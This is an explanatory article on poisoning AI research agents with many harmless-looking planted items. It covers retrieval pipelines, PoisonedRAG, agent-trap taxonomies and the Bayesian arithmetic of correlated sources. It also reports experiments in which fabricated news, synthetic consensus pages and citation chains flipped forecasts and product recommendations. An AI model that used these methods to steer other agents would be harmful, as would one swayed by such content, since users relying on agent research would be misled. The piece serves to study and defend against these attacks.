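# Poisoning an AI agent's sources with many harmless-looking items

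## How an AI agent draws conclusions from sources that others can write to

An AI agent is a language model that searches, reads and acts in several steps to complete a task. One common kind, the research agent, takes a user's question, searches the web, reads some of what it finds (hundreds of pages, in the larger commercial products) and returns a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. Poisoning such an agent's sources means publishing material that will lead it to a conclusion the publisher has chosen. The publisher does not have to break into any system, because the agent's job is to read what strangers have written. The material may be one false page, or it may be many small items that each look ordinary when read alone, which leaves moderators with no single page to find and delete.

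### One question, step by step

Research agents differ in detail but, according to the guide *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), they increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. Forecasting systems are the easiest to follow because their conclusion is a single number. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) built three such systems on small open models and tested them on 500 questions about real events with known outcomes. One question was whether Tether, which issues a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, would be insolvent in 2025.

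The system first writes five search queries to run alongside the question. In retrieval, the step that selects documents for the model to read, software converts every query and every article in a collection of 17.4 million news stories into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the 20 articles whose numbers are closest to the query's. A language model then grades each article's relevance from 1 to 6. The basic version of the system keeps up to ten articles that score at least 4, while a stricter version keeps up to five that score at least 5. The system summarizes the remaining articles in bullet points, which become the context, the text the model has in front of it when it forms its answer. The model estimates the probability five times, and the system reports the median.

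The answer for Tether was 0.15 with genuine news, and Tether did stay solvent. The answer rose to 0.95 when Lu and Zhang added five fabricated articles about reserve shortfalls and regulatory findings.

Every step had worked as designed. The relevance filter checks whether an article is on topic, which has little to do with whether it is true. Across the experiment, the planted articles averaged 5.8 on the scale, while genuine ones averaged 3.4. Taking the median guards against one stray line of reasoning, but all five lines start from the same bullet points, so a falsehood there reaches all five. The model has no other information about Tether's accounts. Deferring to outside sources makes a model less likely to invent facts but more exposed to anyone who can tamper with those sources, which Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the grounding paradox in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead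 Agentic AI?*

Agents that search the live web take some extra steps. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a search first returns titles, addresses and short snippets. The agent uses these to decide which pages to fetch. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans the work, several subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings, and a separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources. Human testers noticed that early versions tended to choose content farms built for search engines over lower-ranked academic papers. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions helped.

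What an agent reads early also shapes what it looks for later. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, treat this feedback as a weak point in its own right, since a planted item can redirect the search as well as affect the answer. They also point out that a poisoned source can pass a citation check, which only confirms that the source supports the sentence in the report.

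### Where outsiders can add text

The crawlers that supply news feeds take in tens of thousands of sites without vetting them, Lu and Zhang note, and anyone can register a new one. The same goes for ordinary web pages.

Forums, wikis and video sites are easier still, because the attacker can add to a page that already ranks well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ran 176 questions through three open research agents. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses these agents retrieved led to user-generated content, meaning pages that ordinary visitors can add to. Reddit accounted for more than half of those in each system. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions, and one retrieved the same product-comparison video for all 11 questions in a group. Among commercial products, 12.1% of the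 citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research pointed to user-generated pages, while OpenAI's product cited such pages only three times in 176 reports. Citations give a lower bound on how many of these pages an agent reads, since it may read a page without citing it.

Reddit blocks simple automated page requests, so the open agents often get only the search engine's snippet of about 25 words. If the snippet includes a sentence that is a tiny part of a long thread, that sentence can make up a third of the text the model gets from that page.

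Attackers can also write to shopping sites and professional networks. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested agents on copies of sites such as Amazon and LinkedIn because users can edit so much of their content, including reviews, comments, posts and bios.

Shared memory, where agents on one team leave records for each other, is a less obvious entry point. In a case from *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), an agent correctly worked out a net price of $4,210.78 but then answered $4,738.42, because a poisoned record of the team's earlier work pointed to that figure. Without the record, agents dismissed the same figure as an arithmetic error. The attacker in that study was already inside the system. An outsider can reach such a memory only when an agent saves notes on a page it has read.

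### The attack, and three things it resembles

In the many-item attack, someone places documents, comments or reviews across several sources to shift an agent's conclusion. Each poisoned item passes every check that examines it alone, because it looks the same as an honest item. The attacker relies on the items' combined effect, and none of them contains an instruction to the agent.

A harmless-looking item can be false. A fabricated report on a company's reserves, for example, can read exactly like a real one, so the text alone is not enough to tell them apart. True items can also cause errors. Luo and colleagues review a study, *Lazy Grounding* (2026), in which entirely true but distracting evidence lowered the accuracy of search agents by 5.9 percentage points on average.

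*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) describes the closest laboratory version of this attack. For each test question, the researchers generated five short paragraphs that lean towards the same wrong answer, with ordinary background making up about four-fifths of each. They scored the text for visible signs of poisoning and rated most of it normal, a far larger share than under a conventional attack. Because they devised the scoring rules themselves, the result shows only that the signs are faint. A careful reader might still find something to object to in a single paragraph, and one of the five supports the false answer fairly openly.

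Prompt injection is a better-known danger than poisoning with harmless-looking items. The attacker hides an instruction in a page, an email or a review, and the model may carry it out because it receives the user's request and the page's text in one stream. Developers respond by training models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, or by scanning for them. Luo and colleagues argue that these defences have nothing to act on when the text contains no instructions. In 3,520 runs in an offline sandbox, they found that prompt injection was nearly ineffective, whereas planted pages that merely introduced a made-up criterion for comparing products put the attacker's choice first in 16% to 28% of reports.

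A single false document has to reach the agent's context and outweigh any honest material there on its own. Spreading the claim over many items makes it easier to outweigh the honest material, but several of the items then have to be retrieved together. Consistent with this, Pereira and colleagues found that their attack grew stronger when the system retrieved more documents per question.

The third related attack is the compositional fragment trap, a term from Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Traps*. An attacker splits a harmful payload, such as text that switches off a model's safety rules, into innocuous pieces and leaves them in separate emails, web pages or documents, where they do harm once cooperating agents put them back together. The payload can't form if any piece is missing, whereas removing one of twenty slanted reviews only makes the agent's conclusion shift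 a little less. Franklin and colleagues call the fragment trap "more hypothetical" and cite only early work on hidden triggers that need several keys. The method in *InceptionRAG* (2026) falls between the two designs. It splits a false answer across documents that look unrelated to the question, so that the model infers the falsehood itself.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker can publish new pages on their own sites and contribute to other people's sites through public comment boxes and edit buttons. They can also run searches to learn which pages come up repeatedly on a topic. They cannot change the model, the search engine or the user's question, and they do not see the queries the agent writes.

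Luo and colleagues rank attackers by capability. The two lowest levels for an active attacker are publishing new pages and editing existing ones. Attackers at higher levels can insert entries directly into search results, through advertising slots or a compromised search tool. Luo and colleagues classified 34 studies, of which 23 assume an attacker who publishes new pages and only three assume one who edits established pages.

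Some experiments give the attacker more than the ability to publish. Zhan and colleagues replaced one, three or five of every ten passages that the search tool returned. This measures the effect of poisoned items once they reach the model, but not how hard it is to get them there. Lu and Zhang instead added their articles to the collection and left the system to retrieve them, which it did for 84% of question-and-article pairs. Success rates from the two designs are therefore not comparable.

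### Where the idea came from

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gave research on the subject its present form. It studies attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which is simpler than an agent because the system retrieves texts once for each question and then answers. For a question Q, the retriever gives every text T in a database a similarity score S(Q, T) and passes the k highest-scoring texts to the model. The attacker picks some questions and a wrong answer for each, then adds a few texts to the database to maximise the attack success rate, which is the fraction of test cases in which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer.

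Zou and colleagues could not solve that optimisation problem directly, so they derived two conditions for each planted text. The retrieval condition is that the text must resemble the question closely enough to rank among the top k. The generation condition is that it must lead the model to the wrong answer when it is the only text in the context. The two can conflict, since a text that just repeats the question ranks very well but does not lead the model to the wrong answer. They therefore composed each text from two parts, one for each condition.

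An attack that planted five texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 clean ones had a 97% success rate on a standard set of questions against the models of the time. The attacker could not read the database or query the model or the retriever, and did not alter any training data.

The poison share is the fraction of a set of items that the attacker placed. Five texts among 2.7 million is a poison share of about two in a million. But retrieval gives the model only a handful of those texts, and the poison share among them can be large. The central objection in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) is that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer.

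PoisonedRAG differs from the many-item attack on agents in that each of its texts is meant to be sufficient alone and its attacker knows the exact question. Luo and colleagues add that an agent rewrites its queries, searches many times, and relies on a commercial search engine whose ranking the attacker cannot compute. Repeated searching dilutes the influence of a single planted document, but amplifies it if the document steers the next query.

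In late 2025, *Distributional AGI Safety* used the term "agent traps" for text planted in web pages and databases to hijack an agent's instruction-following. The next year, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind widened the term to any content designed to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent, and sorted the traps by the part of the system they target.

| Class of trap | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
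| Content injection | Perception | Commands in a page's code that human visitors do not see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted or authoritative wording that tilts a summary |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in a knowledge base |
| Behavioural control | Action | Text that induces an agent to send out private data |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | Fragment traps; many fake identities under one actor |
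| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Output that wears down a reviewer's attention |

Franklin and colleagues' classification has no separate entry for the many-item attack. The wording of the items fits under semantic manipulation, and their route into a knowledge base fits under cognitive state traps. The use of many items resembles a Sybil attack, in which one actor runs many false identities to sway a group, though Franklin and colleagues are thinking more of fake agents there than of fake web pages. They warn that the classes overlap and that researchers have studied some far more than others. The paper classifies other people's findings and contains no experiment on an attack that combines these features.

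### What researchers disagree about

Researchers disagree about why poisoning with many harmless-looking items works. Some attribute it to agreement among the items. Several attacker-made sources that seem independent and agree with one another form a synthetic consensus, which misleads a model that treats agreement as confirmation. Others attribute it to placement. Zhang and colleagues changed agents' reports with about 13 words on a single frequently retrieved page, which suggests that additional items may mostly add chances of being read. If so, five sources should be no more effective than one when the model has seen the same amount of planted text.

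To detect this kind of poisoning, some researchers would look for signs of a coordinated campaign instead of judging each item alone, because posts that pass one by one may still share timing, wording or origin. Another approach limits each source's influence, for instance by having the agent answer from each document separately and taking the median. This works only while the attacker's documents are in the minority. The agent could also give weight to agreement only between independent sources, meaning those whose errors have no common cause, but it would need trustworthy information about who published what. Finally, a more sceptical model might discount doubtful evidence unaided. *HAE-GEO* (2026), a benchmark that Luo and colleagues review, gives some reason for caution about this. Instructions to verify made agents check more, but the checking rarely led them to correct a claim they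 had already accepted.

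## How weak pieces of evidence add up to a wrong conclusion

These disagreements are about how models and attackers behave. All sides accept the underlying arithmetic, which starts with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 10% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9.

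Suppose 30% of the reviews of a laptop with a faulty battery complain about the battery, compared with 20% of the reviews of a laptop with a sound one, since some customers always complain about batteries. A complaint is then 1.5 times as likely if the battery is faulty as if it is sound. This figure is the item's likelihood ratio, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that the odds after seeing an item are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the odds of a faulty battery start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, one complaint raises them to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. That is weak evidence, which would hardly change a sensible reader's mind.

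With several items, the ratios multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Customers' complaints about a battery add up quickly only if they are independent in the sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out. Whether we assume the battery is faulty or sound, one customer's complaint must not make the next customer's any more or less likely.

| Complaints, treated as independent | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the battery is faulty |
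|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 27% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 56% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 86.5% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 99.7% |

If one person wrote all ten complaints, they are not independent, and the correct factor for each is its likelihood ratio given the complaints already seen. A reader who has seen the first complaint, and knows that its author meant to post ten, can expect the other nine whether or not the battery is faulty. Each of those nine has a ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at about 14%. If the author is an attacker who would have posted the complaint about any laptop, the first complaint also has a ratio of 1, and the probability should stay at 10%. Sources that share only some of their information should count as more than one source but fewer than their full number, which is why some researchers try to estimate an effective number of sources.

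The two readers have seen the same ten texts, and one arrives at 86.5% and the other at 14% only because they make different assumptions about where the texts came from.

### Why checking items one at a time does not help

A detector that flags suspicious reviews is a source of evidence too, so the same rule applies to it. The likelihood ratio of a positive test is the rate at which the test catches real cases divided by the rate at which it raises false alarms. If the planted complaints look just like honest ones, the detector flags both at the same rate, the ratio is 1, and a flag is no evidence that a complaint was planted. A filter strict enough to remove 90% of the planted complaints would also remove 90% of the honest ones, and an agent that relied on it would miss real battery faults.

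Real attackers may not match genuine items perfectly, and the further they fall short, the more of their items a check on single items will catch. If the match is perfect, even a better detector can't tell a planted item from a genuine one, and any difference can be found only in the set as a whole. For example, even for a faulty laptop, the chance of finding ten complaints in ten randomly chosen reviews would be about six in a million. Statistical tests on sets of items look for patterns of this kind.

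Honest reviews correct the error, but slowly. A review with no battery complaint has a likelihood ratio of 70/80, or 0.875, so it takes about 30 such reviews to cancel ten complaints. If an agent reads ten honest reviews of a sound laptop, two with the complaint and eight without, its estimate of the probability of a fault falls from 10% to 8%. Adding ten planted complaints raises the estimate to 83%.

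### Averages and thresholds

Sometimes an agent has to average its evidence, for instance when it compares products by their star ratings. Let *p* be the poison share and *d* the gap between the average planted value and the average honest value. Then:

new average = honest average + *p* × *d*

Suppose a laptop's honest reviews average 4.1 stars, and an attacker adds three-star reviews until the added reviews make up a fifth of the total. The average falls by 0.2 × 1.1, or 0.22, to 3.88. Three stars is an unremarkable rating and the drop is small, but an agent told to shortlist only laptops rated four stars or more will now leave this one out. A laptop with an honest average of 4.6 would drop further, to 4.28, but stay on the list. A small shift is most useful to the attacker when the honest average is already close to the cutoff.

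Averaging limits how far the attacker can move the result, since no number of three-star reviews can pull the average below three. Multiplying odds, by contrast, can lead to a conclusion far more extreme than any single item supports. A language model reading a page of notes does neither calculation exactly, so both formulas only approximate what it does.

The threshold effect appeared in the forecasting systems that Lu and Zhang attacked even before they planted anything. When they ran the basic system twice on the same questions with different random seeds, the forecasts differed by only 0.06 on average, but 12% crossed the 50% line. The system's average forecast on genuine news was 0.49, so many forecasts were probably already close to the line. As a control, Lu and Zhang also added five balanced articles per question. These raised the average forecast by just 0.036, but 30% of the forecasts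 that started below the line ended up above it, and 17% went the other way.

Lu and Zhang report a flip rate for attacks, which is the fraction of forecasts that crossed 50% to the attacker's side, out of those that started on the other side. A high flip rate can come from a modest change in the underlying probabilities, and some of the flips would have occurred with harmless articles.

### Misleading with true reports

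None of this requires a false statement. Imagine 100 true reports about a company, 60 favourable and 40 unfavourable. Someone republishes each unfavourable report twice on other sites. There are now 120 unfavourable reports and 60 favourable ones, so the favourable share has fallen from 60% to 33%, even though all 180 reports are true. The average-shift formula gives the same answer. The copies make up 44% of the items (80 of 180), and their favourable share is 0%, which is 60 points below the original share, so the overall share falls by 0.44 × 60, or about 27 points.

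Instead of using copies, the attacker can also draw attention to the genuine findings that suit them. Tobacco companies did this in the 1950s. Their research committee promoted independent studies that happened to favour the industry, including in a pamphlet it sent to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers in 1954. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a simulation to test whether such a tactic could work on people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

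In the simulation, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better. In each round, those who favour the new treatment try it a fixed number of times, share the results with their neighbours and update their beliefs. Policymakers start out sceptical of the new treatment and run no tests. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only those genuine results in which the new treatment did badly. Under many settings, the scientists became more than 99% sure that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse.

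The policymakers gave each result its correct weight but mistook the propagandist's selection for a fair sample. Someone who knew how the propagandist chose results would learn much less from each one, because a few bad results turn up whichever treatment is better.

Honest studies give misleading results more often when they are small. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with ten patients will have more failures than successes. With 100 patients, about 13% will, and with 1,000, fewer than one in a thousand. Accordingly, Weatherall and colleagues found that the propagandist did best when studies were small and the real difference between the treatments was slight.

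They also gave the propagandist a research budget. One large study of 1,000 trials will almost certainly confirm that the new treatment is better, which leaves the propagandist nothing useful to publish. But if the same trials are run as 1,000 studies of one patient each, about 450 will be failures, and the propagandist can publish only those. A customer review is in effect a study of one patient, so reviews are very well suited to this kind of selection.

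Policymakers who listened to more of the scientists were harder to mislead. But if they kept listening to the same number, adding scientists to the community often made the policymakers easier to mislead, because the propagandist had more stray results to choose from. An agent that reads a fixed number of pages from a growing web is in a somewhat similar position. The distortion can also occur without bad intent. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result from each side in every round, the policymakers were slower to accept the better treatment.

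The propagandist was persuasive partly because a policymaker could hear of the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist, and count it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist became weaker, particularly against policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern remained. A selective sample can therefore mislead even a reader who discards duplicates.

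### Counting the same source twice

The economics paper *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. In such a group, a person's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as on how accurate they are. Failing to allow for repetition is now more often called correlation neglect, which means treating sources that share information as though they were independent.

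*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested for correlation neglect at the University of Bonn. Participants, mostly students, earned money for accurately estimating how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced an unbiased guess. One group saw all four guesses. The other group saw the first computer's guess and three averages, each combining that guess with one other computer's. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could work out the other three guesses from the averages. The instructions explained all this, and participants had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin.

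In one round, the first group saw four computers' guesses of 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where each of the last three numbers is the average of the first computer's guess and one other computer's guess. Simply averaging the second group's numbers gives 9.88, because the first computer's guess now has 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. Enke and Zimmermann found a significant difference between the groups in the predicted direction in nine of the ten rounds.

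Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale from 0 (fully corrects for the overlap) to 1 (takes every number at face value). The median in the second group was 0.68, and tripling the payments left it almost unchanged at 0.65. Most people were close to one end of the scale or the other. The error largely disappeared in a simpler version with two computers and one average, where the median was 0. The median rose to 0.25 when participants saw more messages built from the same two guesses, although the sums were no harder. Seeing more messages seems to make the overlap harder to notice, which would help an attacker who plants many items.

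People can overlook the overlap between sources even when they know that it matters. In four experiments described in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion from one primary source as in a conclusion from several independent sources. This was true even just after they had said that agreement among independent sources was more believable. All of this evidence is about people, so it doesn't show whether language models make the same mistake.

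In theory, ignoring the correlation between sources can badly mislead a reader. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, considers a reader who knows how reliable each source is but assumes that the sources are independent. Suppose that a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and that ten sources each give the right answer 60% of the time, so that each answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Someone secretly coordinates the sources so that all ten are right one time in three, and four are right and six wrong the rest of the time. Each source is still right 60% of the time overall, so its track record matches what the reader believes. But when the answers split, the reader multiplies the ratios and gives the truth a probability of only 31%, and so favours the wrong answer two times out of three.

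Levy and colleagues prove that as the number of sources grows, a coordinator can mislead this reader with a probability approaching 100%, using sources that each carry almost no information. A reader who knew the pattern would never be fooled, because a six-to-four split always means that the majority is wrong. The three economists call their result a worst case. It assumes that the coordinator can commit to a pattern in advance and use any number of sources, and that the reader suspects no connection between them.

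### Share of the collection and share of the context

The poison share in these calculations is the planted fraction of the documents the agent sees. Lu and Zhang's five planted articles made up about three in ten million of their news collection and would not have noticeably changed an average over the whole collection, but the agent sees only the few documents that retrieval selects. An article about football therefore does not dilute a planted article about Tether's reserves. If the model ends up with *k* documents and *a* of them are planted, the poison share is *a*/*k*. This share depends not on the size of the collection but on how many honest documents cover the same narrow subject and whether they rank above the planted ones.

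For the same reason, attackers need little access. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and note that their attack would need only a few edits.

In Lu and Zhang's basic system, the relevance filter kept ten documents, of which an average of 4.1 (41%) were planted. In the stricter version, it kept five, of which an average of 3.7 (74%) were planted. The stricter filter made forecasts more accurate on genuine news, but it increased the planted share because it discarded a larger proportion of the genuine articles than of the planted ones.

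The effect on the forecasts grew much less than the share of planted articles did. After subtracting the effect of the balanced control articles, the planted ones raised the basic system's forecasts by 0.18 and the stricter system's by 0.22. This comparison doesn't cleanly test the average-shift formula, because the stricter system's instructions also included relying on base rates and discounting speculative coverage. Within the basic system, the shift reached 0.39 on questions where planted articles made up at least three-quarters of the context, compared with 0.215 over all questions (both before subtracting the control). Those questions may also have had little genuine coverage to offset the planted articles.

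Five planted articles pushed 74% of the basic system's eligible forecasts over the threshold, even though their share was only 41%. Many genuine articles about a company mention its solvency only in passing or not at all, so four planted articles out of ten can easily be the majority of those that address the question. The result is therefore compatible with the objection in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that attacks like PoisonedRAG need to outnumber the opposing texts, because that objection counts only texts that give the correct answer as opposing.

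## The view that apparent agreement among sources misleads agents

A reader who mistakes ten complaints by one author for complaints from ten customers ends up 86.5% sure that the battery is faulty. Several groups of researchers hold that language models read in much the same way, and that this is why planting many harmless-looking items works. They argue that a model receives a series of texts with little to show who wrote each one or where its information came from. Agreement among honest, independent sources is good evidence, so an agent that ignored it would do research poorly. But an attacker can manufacture agreement by adding a few pages, and the text alone may not reveal this. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the content of two matching reports can be right both when the second is a copy and when it is an independent confirmation.

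Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* that safety training against suspicious instructions does not help against a false consensus, because it contains no such instructions. They also suggest that a forged credential at least gives a model something to check, whereas a handful of ordinary pages that agree does not. The survey by Luo and colleagues lists such coordinated pages as a separate attack class, the "corroboration trap".

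### Copies counted as confirmations

The cleanest tests use claims that a model cannot already know anything about. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. With no supporting report, the models accepted almost none. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6% of the claims when given one news report and 71% when given three word-for-word copies of that report under the names of different outlets. The share rose from 21% to 90% for phi4, a somewhat larger model from Microsoft. A note that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story did not significantly change either model's acceptance rate.

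When phi4 could also answer that it was unsure, it gave that answer for 68% of the claims after one report, but for only 4% after three copies. Forcing the models to choose between true and false therefore does not explain the result. Prior knowledge gave some protection. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of false claims that contradicted well-known facts only from 7% to 24%.

However, both models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three (44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4), and the longer prompt does not explain the drop in phi4.

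It is also unclear what a model counts as a separate source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting statements about a fictional person, place or organisation, one from a government agency and one from a social media user. The models tended to prefer the agency's statement. Repeating the user's statement under a second user's name reversed that preference in all 13, with an average change of 34 percentage points. Repeating it under the same user's name, which added no new source, had nearly the same effect (30 points). Putting both users' names above a single copy of the statement produced a change of only 6 points.

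Those models seem to react to repeated text more than to the number of people behind it. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, Llama 3.2 did the opposite and accepted none of the claims if all three copies came from one outlet. Presentation can matter even when the words stay the same. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) divided 160 words from one source among four records instead of one, which increased the text's influence on four small models by 10 to 33 percentage points. Paraphrased repetition also influences models, according to *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), although larger models gave steadier answers.

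More capable models are harder to fool with plain copies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims about invented people after one report and 76% after three copies, which is not a significant rise. When a note identified the copies as reprints, it rejected every claim or gave no verdict. But it accepted every claim when the three reports had different wording, and rewording takes an attacker almost no effort. Without other information, it is fairly reasonable to trust three differently worded reports from three outlets, and many human readers would do the same, so the attack's success is hard to attribute to bad reasoning alone.

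The best current models can account for dependence among sources when they are told about it. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave models six reports from two sources and stated exactly how closely reports from the same source tended to err together. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, but the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies as about 2.9 separate reports instead of one. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), telling models whether reports had separate origins changed their choices by between almost nothing and 70 percentage points, depending on the model. An attacker's pages come with no such description, and these results don't show how models weigh sources without one.

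### Planted news and forecasts

Lu and Zhang tested a whole retrieval system instead of a prepared prompt. Their 500 questions came from four forecasting platforms, mainly the prediction market Polymarket, and only 15% of the events happened. The basic and the stricter system both ran on Qwen2.5-7B, and a third system used the basic design with Hermes 3. Both models date from 2024 and have 7 to 8 billion parameters, a rough measure of model size. The systems could retrieve only news that a crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date, so they could not look up the outcome.

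A language model wrote the planted articles in eight journalistic formats, including breaking news, analysis and an expert round table. All the articles for a question supported the same answer, so together they looked like coverage by several newsrooms.

In the basic system, a single article arguing for "yes" flipped 56% of the forecasts that had started below 50%. Three articles flipped 70%, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%. The average forecast rose by 0.13 with one article and by 0.27 with ten. The balanced control articles flipped 30% of the same forecasts, so the slant of the five planted articles accounts for 44 of the 74 percentage points.

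To measure the damage to accuracy, Lu and Zhang used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Tether stayed solvent, so the original forecast of 0.15 scores 0.02 and the poisoned forecast of 0.95 scores 0.90. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. The table shows results with five planted articles per question, all arguing for "yes".

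| System | Shift beyond the control | Forecasts flipped | Brier score, genuine news | Brier score, balanced articles added | Brier score, planted articles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.18 | 74% | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.451 |
| Stricter | 0.22 | 77% | 0.184 | 0.227 | 0.432 |
| Basic, with Hermes 3 | 0.13 | 76% | 0.226 | 0.252 | 0.367 |

Qwen2.5-7B wrote all the articles, including those that misled Hermes 3, so an attacker need not know which model the target uses.

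The systems forecast poorly even without planted articles. Answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127 (lower is better), which beats all of them, and market prices scored 0.074. The systems mainly erred by overestimating the chance of "yes", and their forecasts rose as they retrieved more articles. Planted articles arguing for "no" therefore improved the basic system's score from 0.250 to 0.217, even though they flipped 62% of eligible forecasts. An attacker who always argued against the system's original forecast worsened the scores to 0.346 for the basic system and 0.372 for the stricter one.

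The more accurate system was easier to push, partly because its filter discarded mostly genuine articles, which raised the planted share in its context. Its extra instructions were to be wary of reports from a single source, and to move far from the base rate (how often events of this kind happen) only for concrete, confirmed developments. These did not help either, because fabricated news can describe such developments as easily as real news can, and with nearly four planted articles in the context on average, no claim had to rest on a single source. The stricter system's forecasts also started lower, at 0.39 on average against 0.49, which left more room to rise. The two systems differed clearly in average shift but only slightly in flip rate, where 74% and 77% are within each other's margin of error.

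The same articles raised the basic system's forecasts by 0.21 to 0.22 whether their labels named a major news agency, an obscure site or one of the most common outlets in the collection. This fits the idea that the model responds to how many sources agree, regardless of who they are. However, the forecast is based on a bullet-point summary, which may have dropped the publisher's name.

The balanced control shows that extra coverage of a topic is not enough unless the articles lean the same way. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of agreement from other advantages of having more articles. One article alone achieved more than half of what ten did. Additional articles also make it more likely that one ranks first in the search results. Forecasts rose by 0.26 when a planted article ranked first, compared with 0.08 when the best one ranked seventh or lower. Lu and Zhang did not test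 ten copies of one article against ten different ones.

Unlike the naive reader, the basic system did not give every additional article full weight. On a rough calculation, if each of ten articles had raised the odds as much as the first did, a typical forecast would have risen from 0.49 to above 0.99. The actual average was about 0.76. Part of the gap arose because not every planted article reached the context, but the later articles clearly added much less than the first. Lu and Zhang also found the basic system badly wrong on some questions where genuine coverage pointed the wrong way, such as reports of an apology letter from Ukraine's president to Donald Trump. They think this suggests that the model treats any relevant article as strong evidence. If so, a second source may help an attacker without being necessary, at least with models this small. They note that larger commercial models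 may be less easily swayed.

### Invented products and false consensus

Chen and colleagues tested larger and newer models on a different task. Their framework, SearchGEO, tests whether an agent will recommend a product or service that exists only on the attacker's pages. (GEO stands for generative engine optimization, the practice of writing web pages so that AI systems will use them.) SearchGEO contains 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. One is about supplements for type 2 diabetes, and the attacker tries to make the agent recommend an invented supplement.

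Each of 13 models answered every question seven times, once with ordinary search results and once under each of six attacks, for 308 cases per model. The agent could run any number of searches. Its first search returned ten real results that Chen and colleagues had saved earlier, and in the attacks, planted results replaced one or three of them. Later searches also returned planted results if they stayed close to the subject, and otherwise went to the live web. A judge model decided whether the answer recommended the attacker's product, counting a recommendation even if it came with a general caution such as "consult a professional".

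| Attack | What the attacker plants | Results replaced | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Commands in parts of a page that visitors do not see | 1 | 0.3% |
| Hidden claims | False evidence in the same hidden places | 1 | 2.4% |
| Misleading snippet | A claim in the search snippet that the page itself does not contain | 1 | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | One page that looks like an institutional or expert source | 1 | 14.2% |
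| Synthetic consensus | Three different kinds of page that agree without citing one another | 3 | 24.8% |
| Citation chain | An authoritative page, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 3 | 37.2% |

In the 572 runs without planted pages, no model recommended any of the invented products, so the planted pages caused the successes. The averages combine models whose overall rates ranged from 0% to 31.4%.

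Hidden commands almost never worked, while visible pages with an ordinary-looking recommendation often did, as Chen and colleagues' argument about safety training predicts. The rise in success rate from 14.2% for one forged authority to 24.8% for synthetic consensus is harder to interpret, because the consensus pages also took up three results instead of one. However, in Chen and colleagues' follow-up on a single model, adding distinct sources raised the success rate, while repeating the same source did not.

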